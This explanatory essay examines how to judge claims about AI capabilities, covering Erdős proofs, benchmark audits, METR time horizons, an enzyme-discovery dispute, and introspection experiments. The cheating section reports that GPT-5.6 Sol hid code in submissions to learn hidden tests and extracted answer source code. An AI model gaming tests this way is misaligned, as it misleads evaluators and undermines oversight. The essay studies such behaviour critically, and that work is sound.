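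Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős* how they checked the result. Astra had to write its argument in Lean, a programming language for proofs, on a virtual machine with no network access. A separate program called Comparator confirmed that Astra had proved exactly the statement it was given, with no extra assumptions. Comparator also replayed the whole proof through the core of Lean, which decides whether each step is valid. The check is built to withstand cheating. For example, if a model redefined a term in the conjecture to make it trivial, Comparator would reject the proof.

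The proof is correct unless this software has a bug. Astra worked alone on a sealed machine, so Astra and its scaffold clearly produced the proof. Both conclusions are more certain than most observations about language models.

Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what the mathematician meant, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of some earlier Astra proofs. Resolving the statement doesn't always settle the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another system that resolved nine Lean statements from seven Erdős problems, but only four of the problems were unambiguously settled. In one of the others, the answer depended on what Erdős had meant by "density".

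Even a perfect proof does not show how often the system would succeed, what resources it would need, or how much of the argument was already in the literature.

### How many attempts?

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the user publishes only the successful transcript, readers can't tell this model from one that succeeds every time. Even a success that really was the first attempt is weak evidence of a high success rate. One success in one attempt is compatible with a rate as low as 5%, by the same reasoning that gave an upper bound for repeated failure.

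The attempts can come from different people. Suppose a thousand people each try the same task once with a model that succeeds one time in 500. The chance that at least one of them gets a success is about 86%, and anyone who does can truthfully say it worked the first time.

Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained about AI mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced ten new results in mathematics and computer science. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many.

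For someone who only wants the proof, the missing failures matter mainly because of cost. If each attempt costs $c$ dollars and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of a success is $c/p$, and Lean will show which proof works. An unreliable model can therefore be part of a fairly reliable system if the system has an automatic check and enough money for repeated attempts. It is reasonable to say that this system has the capability, but the claim would be misleading for a user who asks once and can't check the answer.

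The check must rarely accept wrong answers, though, because more attempts give it more chances to do so. Suppose a model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and the check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones will pass, so about ten out of eleven accepted answers are wrong.

### Searching for a prompt

A similar problem affects success rates when a tester tries many prompts and reports the best score. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on 100 questions, and with every prompt the model would answer 60% of such questions correctly in the long run. Some prompts will score higher than others by chance. If the scores vary independently, the best score will average about 71%. With only 20 questions, it will average about 83%.

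Real prompts don't vary independently, because they tend to succeed on the same easy questions. Suppose instead that every prompt gets the same 40 of the 100 questions right, gets another 20 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 40. The true rate is still 60%, but the best prompt will now score about 67%. This inflation is smaller, but it still exceeds many of the differences between models that people argue about.

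To correct this, the tester needs to try the winning prompt, unchanged, on new questions. Running it again on the same questions isn't enough, even at a higher temperature. The prompt may happen to suit those questions, perhaps because its worked example resembles several of them.

METR keeps its practice tasks separate from its main test for time horizons, in which the model attempts each task six times. If a tester uses results from the main test to change the setup, such as by improving the prompt, and then runs the same test again, the main test's tasks have become practice tasks too.

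If there are no new questions, the tester should at least report how many prompts they tried, so that readers can discount the best score. Preregistration, which Starace and Gringras used in their studies of scaffolds, also helps because it stops a tester from choosing the scoring rule, or deciding which runs to exclude, after seeing which choice looks best.

### Sixty-eight open problems

FrontierMath Erdős is an attempt to supply the missing count of how many mathematics problems models try, including those they fail to solve. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems. He chose 68 he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI then gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Nobody helped the models, and Epoch reported every failure.

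Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With so few successes, Astra's success rate on similar problems could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%.

The disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture is not one of the two because it cost $405, and Epoch counted only solutions that cost $300 or less. Epoch applied this limit after recalculating the costs. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the attempts were made, so Epoch's software used an older model's rates and gave every attempt nearly twice the intended budget. The correction is sensible but imperfect, because Astra could see how much money it supposedly had left and might have worked differently if it had seen the true figure.

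Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different versions of the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
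| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that five out of 68 is not a benchmark score, because budgets, agents and numbers of attempts varied.

The repeated attempts show that the chance of success varies widely between problems, rather than being 3% on each. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would have a probability of less than one in a billion if its chance each time were 3%. It can evidently solve that problem reliably. But it failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems. METR found a similar pattern in GPT-5 on software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third.

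Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs about $10,000 on average, based on the $300 budget and the 3% success rate. That average applies to someone who works through a list of similar problems and accepts a solution to any of them. Someone who spends $10,000 on one chosen problem may fail in all 33 attempts.

Repeated solutions to the same problem can also show whether the model depends on one lucky idea. At first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, that the four proofs of problem 126 also contained three, and that Astra's two disproofs of problem 1 seemed essentially the same. They warn that judging this properly will take time, and that an open problem may turn out to need only a small change to a known method.

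The benchmark requires a model both to find an argument and to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof settling another Erdős problem ran to 1.2 million lines in Lean. A 3% score may therefore greatly understate how often Astra can find a proof, though its successes are sound.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes many of these solutions to a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The 17 solutions are much stronger evidence of what is possible than 2 out of 68, but 17 out of 68 isn't a success rate, because the proofs did not come from a fixed number of attempts at a known cost. Epoch lists its official runs, its other attempts and outside solutions separately, so readers can use each for the right purpose.

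### Remembered fixes and faulty tests

None of the 68 problems had a known solution when Epoch tested Astra on them, so Astra could not have memorised one. Most benchmarks lack this protection. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. The model sees a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests.

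OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. These flaws make good solutions fail, so on their own they lead testers to underestimate a model.

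Some successes are suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1, so it passed partly because it remembered the project's history.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and repair from its identification number alone. A model might have solved a task without remembering the repair, but if it does remember the repair, its correct answer is weak evidence of problem solving.

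The audit doesn't show how many successes came from memory, or how many of the 362 tasks it left out are flawed. Still, a newer model could score a few points higher on this benchmark only because it had seen more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

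Some of those passes could be legitimate, since a model may write a good solution and guess a detail that an unfair test requires. Others may come from tests that check too little and accept an incomplete repair. Human reviewers considered such lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. A benchmark can therefore overstate a model's ability on some tasks and understate it on others, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

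### Cheating

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its preliminary submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

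To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length $t$ at which the formula gives a success probability of one half. The estimate of $h$ depends heavily on the longest tasks, where the model sometimes fails. It also depends on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated.

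| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the figures come out in this order. Suppose that in ten runs on 16-hour tasks, the model succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester drops those runs, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success. The time horizon is therefore below, at or above 16 hours, respectively.

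METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is the right rule for the claim that the model completed the task as instructed, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out runs with cheating assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the rest. It also left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks, so the curve there is largely a guess, and the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work.

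Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the question is whether the model can get the test to report a pass. Finding a hole in a test is a skill relevant to computer security, but it doesn't show that a model can do a 270-hour software project. That figure is also far above 16 hours, the longest task length METR considers reliable.

METR does not treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. The wording of the instructions can also affect how much a model cheats, so the rate of cheating partly reflects the setup. METR can reclassify only the cheating it finds.

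### Finding an answer that already exists

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

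The mathematician Mark Sellke had described the same results more carefully, and accurately, as ten problems "listed as open" on Bloom's website. The label meant that Bloom knew of no solution in the literature, and it was a mistake to conclude from it that nobody had solved the problems.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. This seems too harsh if, as Bloom put it, the model had found references. Finding solutions that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work, and the ten results are good evidence that GPT-5 could do it, but not that it could prove new theorems.

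Within a year, AI systems had solved open Erdős problems, including some famous ones. Bloom and Adamczewski called the solutions to three of them "a watershed moment". The 2025 claim was wrong about what GPT-5 had done, but that error was a poor guide to what later models would do.

### The enzyme dispute

It is harder to tell what a model contributed when nobody has published the answer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

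*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from RNA, in roughly 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside one of the enzymes in a virus that infects bacteria. Scientists already knew of the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was its arrangement with the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the results.

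Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same systems for four years. His account appears in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026), first published in The New York Times. The group had not published its findings, but it had regularly used Claude and had given it drafts of a manuscript and of Mestre's dissertation. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved in his research.

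Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre said he couldn't be sure his work had played a part. He was suspicious because the repeats are rare and hard to distinguish from random sequences, and because Claude had supported its finding with data from a 2022 experiment that his group had analysed a year earlier. But he accepted that coincidences happen and that people in the field do similar work.

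Mestre's records count heavily against the claim that the system was new to science, although apparently no description had been published. Claude could still have worked the system out from the DNA, even if Mestre was years ahead. An independent rediscovery would be just as good evidence of Claude's ability as a first discovery, and perhaps better, because an expert who already knows the answer can judge it.

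If Anthropic's statement is correct, Mestre's work did not contribute to Claude's result in the most direct way, though it could have contributed in others. A biotechnology company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering the enzymes in 2023, and such applications normally become public after 18 months. The application would matter a great deal if it described the repeats, but would have helped little with them if it only listed the enzymes.

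Anthropic's scientists also contributed to the search by telling the agents to look for reverse transcriptases and giving them five examples. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports the company's position that people provided only the initial instructions and the laboratory work, while the agents chose which leads to follow. Since Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, outsiders can't tell how far the instructions narrowed the search. One successful search also doesn't show how often others find anything.

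### Telling the explanations apart

Testers can check most of these explanations, sometimes by changing the task so that the explanations predict different results. For example, they could rename the `edit_only` parameter in the hidden tests and state the new name in the task description. A model that reads and follows the description should still pass, while one that relies on memory may write the old name.

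| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| A lucky attempt | Repeat the trial a fixed number of times and report every result |
| A prompt that suits these questions | Fix the prompt and use new questions |
| A remembered answer | Ask for the answer without the materials needed to work it out, then change details of the task |
| A faulty test | Have experts judge a sample of the passing answers |
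| Cheating | Read the transcripts and recalculate the score with cheating counted in different ways |
| An existing solution | Search the literature and ask specialists before announcing the result |
| Human guidance | Publish the prompts and let another group repeat the run with only those |

For the enzyme, a tester could ask the same version of Claude what lies beside these genes, without giving it access to the DNA databases. A correct description of the repeats would be strong evidence that the model had learned about them in training. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence that it had not, because a model may fail to recall something in one setup and use it in another. Anthropic could also repeat the search with the same instructions and count how often the agents pick out the repeats.

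Outsiders can do some of this with any public model, as long as the developer still offers the version that produced the result. But they can't inspect the developer's training data or count attempts it never disclosed. When a claim depends on either, the developer has to publish the records or let someone independent examine them.

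## When does the name of a capability say more than the probing shows?

Suppose a tester has ruled out luck, memorization, faulty tests and cheating as explanations for a model's correct answers, and must now name what the model can do. "It can say what characters in short stories wrongly believe" describes the answers. "It has theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, also covers many things nobody has tested. A model with theory of mind should also notice when a user has misread its last reply, see why a remark at a funeral was tactless, and guess which paragraph of a letter will upset its reader.

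Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers it risky to describe a model with words like "reasoning". Most readers will understand the word as they would if the subject were a person, and assume that the model has related abilities too. Someone who hears that a colleague reasons well may trust her with a complicated contract, and that trust is usually justified.

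The extra predictions are also the best reason to use such names. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "it is just predicting the next token" is true of every answer a language model gives, right or wrong, so nobody can use it to work out which answers to expect. Someone who explains a correct answer by saying that the model has theory of mind predicts further successes, which other people can check for. People overreach when they use the name as if those successes had already been observed.

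### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists face the same problem when they test people. An intelligence test consists of puzzles, so psychologists have to justify the inference from solving puzzles to being intelligent. Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports such an inference. Freiesleben compares three accounts of how to establish it.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of predicted relations. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning consists of narrower tasks such as continuing a number series, working through syllogisms and planning. People who are good at reasoning should also tend to do well on tests of working memory and several other abilities. Before saying that a model reasons, a tester should therefore set out the network and check whether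 the model's scores fit it.

Samuel Messick's account of 1989, later refined by Michael Kane, concerns what people conclude from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

$M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the conclusion, and $A$ is everything else that has to be true for the conclusion to follow. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 story questions correctly. To conclude that it would get about 90% of similar questions right, a tester has to assume that the questions were a fair and large enough sample and that the developer had not trained the model on them. To conclude that it will notice when customers are confused, the tester also has to assume that the stories resemble conversations with customers, so the same score may support only the first conclusion.

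Denny Borsboom's 2004 account of test validity is the strictest. Under it, a test measures a trait only if the trait exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores, as a change in temperature causes a change in a thermometer reading.

| Account | What justifies the name | What "this model has theory of mind" would require |
|---|---|---|
| Network (Cronbach and Meehl) | Scores relate to other scores as a theory predicts | Scores on false beliefs, irony and tact that rise and fall together, and separately from scores in arithmetic |
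| Argument (Messick, Kane) | Evidence supports every step from the score to the conclusion | A stated conclusion, such as "it will notice when customers are confused", and evidence that the test resembles that situation |
| Cause (Borsboom) | The trait exists and produces the scores | Something inside the model that represents beliefs, and different answers when researchers alter it |

Freiesleben prefers the network. He thinks Borsboom's account is too demanding for now, because researchers who study models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular landmark. From Messick's and Kane's account, a tester learns how to defend a conclusion but gets little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. The network is also practical for language models, because a tester can run as many tests on the same model as the budget allows, whereas psychologists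 struggle to get the same people to sit many different tests.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined the statistical methods psychologists use to find the abilities behind a set of test scores. Applied to language models, these methods tend to produce a "capability" that mostly tracks model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on two quite different tests will rise together. A correlation between reasoning and working memory supports the theory in people, but among models it may only show that the sample included both large and small ones.

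Kearns's remedy is a statistical model that estimates the effect of an AI model's size separately from its capabilities. It also helps to look for predictions that two scores should diverge. If theory of mind is more than general skill with text, some models of the same size should be better at it than others without also being better at arithmetic.

Freiesleben admits that abilities may be related differently in language models than in people, but would start from the human theory of how they relate because the public understands the names of abilities in their human sense. That seems right for an announcement. A developer who wants to predict where a model will fail might do better with a network built from the results of other models, even if its abilities have no familiar names.

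### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark designers are well placed to justify the names they give their benchmarks. To find out how often they do, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts then assessed using a questionnaire.

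Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, so only about 41% of all the papers offered a widely agreed definition. Evidence that the benchmark measured what was claimed appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities. Cronbach and Meehl would ask for at least that comparison.

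The tasks often differed from the situations that the names suggest. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used invented ones at least in part. One test of theory of mind, for example, has models read fictional conversations and answer questions about what the speakers believe. More than a third (38.2%) reused material from human exams or other existing sources, which can narrow a test in unintended ways. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict performance with harder numbers.

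Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing models. Many of the rest could not have shown that one model was better than another on their own questions, let alone at reasoning.

Bean and colleagues take GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems. Its designers also described it as useful for studying "informal reasoning", and noted that the difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. A model could therefore lose marks by misreading a question or making an arithmetic error. Bean and colleagues would test those skills separately, and would want an argument before anyone treated results on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning". When researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, probably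 because models had seen the old ones.

The review's percentages are approximate. A single expert was mainly responsible for assessing each paper, and when two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The percentages also leave out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, including some of the best known.

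### False beliefs

Theory of mind was an early test of how much a capability's name can imply beyond what the probing shows. Psychologists often study it with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Someone who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside reads the label. Asked what she thinks is in the bag, a very young child will often say popcorn, because the child knows that popcorn is there.

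In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave stories of this kind to GPT-3, and it did about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then altered the stories slightly. In one version the bag was transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. This would have been easier for a reader tracking what she could see, but Millière and Buckner recount that such changes significantly lowered the scores.

Bayes' rule shows why the altered stories were better evidence than the originals. Let $T$ be the hypothesis that the model tracks beliefs and $R$ the rival hypothesis that it has learned how such stories usually end. After a result $E$, the odds between them are

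$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(R)}.$$

Suppose someone is undecided about $T$ and thinks the model would pass the original story with probability 0.9 if it tracks beliefs and 0.8 if it has only learned the pattern. A pass raises the probability of $T$ from 50% to just 53%. If the chances of passing the altered story are 0.9 and 0.3, a second pass would raise the probability to 77%, and a failure would lower it to 14%. These figures are invented, but any result that both explanations predict about equally well is only weak evidence for one over the other.

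Ullman also argued that even a model that matched people on difficult variations would not necessarily have theory of mind, because tests designed for people rely on assumptions about how people solve them. Millière and Buckner agree. Psychologists have independent grounds for treating theory of mind as a distinct ability in people, since it appears early in life, applies specifically to beings with minds, and can vary independently of general intelligence. Millière and Buckner think a claim about a language model might need comparable support, and they recommend studying the model's internal workings to get it.

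This is close to Borsboom's standard, and whether to insist on it depends on the claim. Someone who says that a model represents beliefs internally, in the way people do, should have to show it. But behaviour alone can justify the weaker claim that the model will keep track of what each character knows in new and unusual stories, as long as the test stories really are new and unusual.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used a wider range of tests, including irony, hints and faux pas, and compared the models with 1,907 people, which is closer to what the network account requires. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on several tests but poorly at recognising faux pas, where Meta's Llama 2 seemed to do better than people. Follow-up questions showed that both faux pas results were misleading. GPT-4 had been reluctant to commit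 itself about what the speaker knew, and did well when asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not. Llama 2 appeared to assume that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story, which is the right answer when someone has made a faux pas.

These results are for models from 2022 and 2023, and a current model may handle a transparent bag correctly. Its training data may also include several years of discussion of that example, so a tester today would need different alterations.

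### Injected thoughts

Introspection, the ability to observe one's own thoughts, is harder to test. Training data are full of people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing one whatever is going on inside it. To address this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known "thought" into the model and asked whether it noticed anything. His employer, Anthropic, had announced the work in October 2025 under a slightly more modest title, *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

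A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey asked Claude models to talk about a word, such as "bread", and recorded the activations at one layer just before the answer. He subtracted the average for other words, which left a list of numbers, $v$, that roughly represents the concept of bread. He could then add it to the activations $h$ while the model was working on something else:

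$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. If it is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model rambles about the concept or produces garbled text.

Lindsey told the model that he could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written an odd word can notice the word by reading its own text. In one trial that didn't count, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

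Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released models tested claimed to detect anything, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3%. Picking the best layer and strength will have inflated the 20% somewhat, but it can't explain the whole result, because a model that was guessing would hardly ever both claim a detection and name the right word out of 50.

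Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. Alternatively, the model might claim a detection because the injection makes it more likely to talk about the concept, such as bread. So he tried a version in which the model could talk about any topic if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

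The result depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models", Jack Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own text. The model must also represent the state internally as a state, rather than just being more likely to say the related word. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. He also used few prompts, and his experiments injected concepts into the model's activations, which doesn't happen in normal use.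 When a model adds that the injected thought feels "overly intense", it may be making that up.

Lindsey also did not find one general faculty of introspection. In another experiment, he forced the model to answer "bread" to an unrelated question and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model said the answer was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread beforehand, it tended to say it had meant to, and invented a reason. This worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. Injecting at the best layer for detection, about two thirds of the way through, had no such effect. Lindsey thinks the most ordinary explanation is a collection of narrow mechanisms, each good for one task. If he is right, success on one task is weak evidence about the others, though calling them all "introspection" makes it easy to treat it as strong evidence.

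### Noticing without knowing what

Other researchers soon repeated the main experiment on models whose parameters anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported detecting an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither did so in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). They named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of coherent answers for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

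Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The others tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models could partly identify what the researchers had injected, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it, such as "sea" for "boat". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and fill in a typical word.

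The paper attributes the correct guesses to the injection itself. Adding the concept of bread to a model's activations makes it more likely to write "bread", whether or not it has detected the injection. Three more experiments support this. When the injection stopped at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, Qwen detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. Putting the concept's word into the conversation beforehand improved Qwen's correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. Qwen's wrong guesses came after about 12 words and its correct ones after 15 to 43, as though the injection took time to outweigh the model's tendency to say "apple".

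Lindsey had partly expected this. He wrote that naming the concept is unsurprising once a model has detected an injection, and that the detection is what needs explaining. But he counted a success only when the model did both, so a reader could easily take the 20% as the rate at which Opus 4.1 can identify its own thoughts.

Lederman and Mahowald also found a weakness in the evidence that the model notices injections. Like Lindsey, they saw little tendency to say yes to simple unrelated questions, but they also tested Qwen on control questions that closely resembled the real one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one layer and strength, it said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said yes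 to the real question more often than to any of these at the layers they focused on, so they believe part of the effect is genuine. A control question can be too easy. Lindsey's unrelated questions, for example, ruled out a general habit of saying yes but not a habit of saying yes to strange questions about injected experiences.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more confident in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later study co-written by Lindsey. They report moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts, whereas Lederman and Mahowald call the effect highly sensitive to the prompt. Both groups may be right about their own experiments. Neither found any false alarms, which are yes answers when nothing has been injected. But Qwen's strange answers about hands and cows came during injections, so a low false alarm rate can't rule them out. Their paper also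 mentions an experiment in which a model detected injections at better than chance without having to answer yes or no, which is harder to explain as a habit of agreeing.

The models' answers may also understate what they detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the probabilities that open models assign to possible answers, even when the models denied noticing anything. Lederman and Mahowald similarly found that when their models answered no after an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but the last layers suppressed this signal.

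Training can elicit a behaviour the model was already capable of, or it can create a new one. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small, 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts, including ones it had not met in training. In another experiment, mentioned in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a little fine-tuning produced up to 95.5% accuracy at detection and 71.2% at naming new concepts. So a model can learn to use information about the concept, even if the untrained models in Lederman and Mahowald's study hardly did. The behaviour also doesn't require an especially capable model, which makes it weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

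These experiments have established little more than that a model sometimes notices when someone has disturbed its activations. The term "introspective awareness" also suggests that a model can tell users how it reached an answer or why it recommended one product over another. Lindsey himself cites research in which models gave wrong accounts of how they did arithmetic, so some models lack at least one of these abilities.

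Lederman and Mahowald nevertheless keep the word "introspection". They compare their finding to an influential theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour after the fact. If human introspection works that way, the word means less than most readers think, and the models' version looks less deficient. The disagreement is then partly about how people introspect. It also matters because some philosophical theories hold that a mind is conscious if it represents its own states in the right way. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results.

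### The chimpanzee comparison

Scientists faced a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when several groups taught sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan, and some people thought she had invented a new word. She may equally have been naming the water and the bird separately. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers.

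*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares that research with recent work on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It says the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for, and it urges researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes. The comparison also applies to other traits. A transcript in which a model appears to deceive someone is as striking as Washoe's swan, and it also leaves open what else could have produced it.

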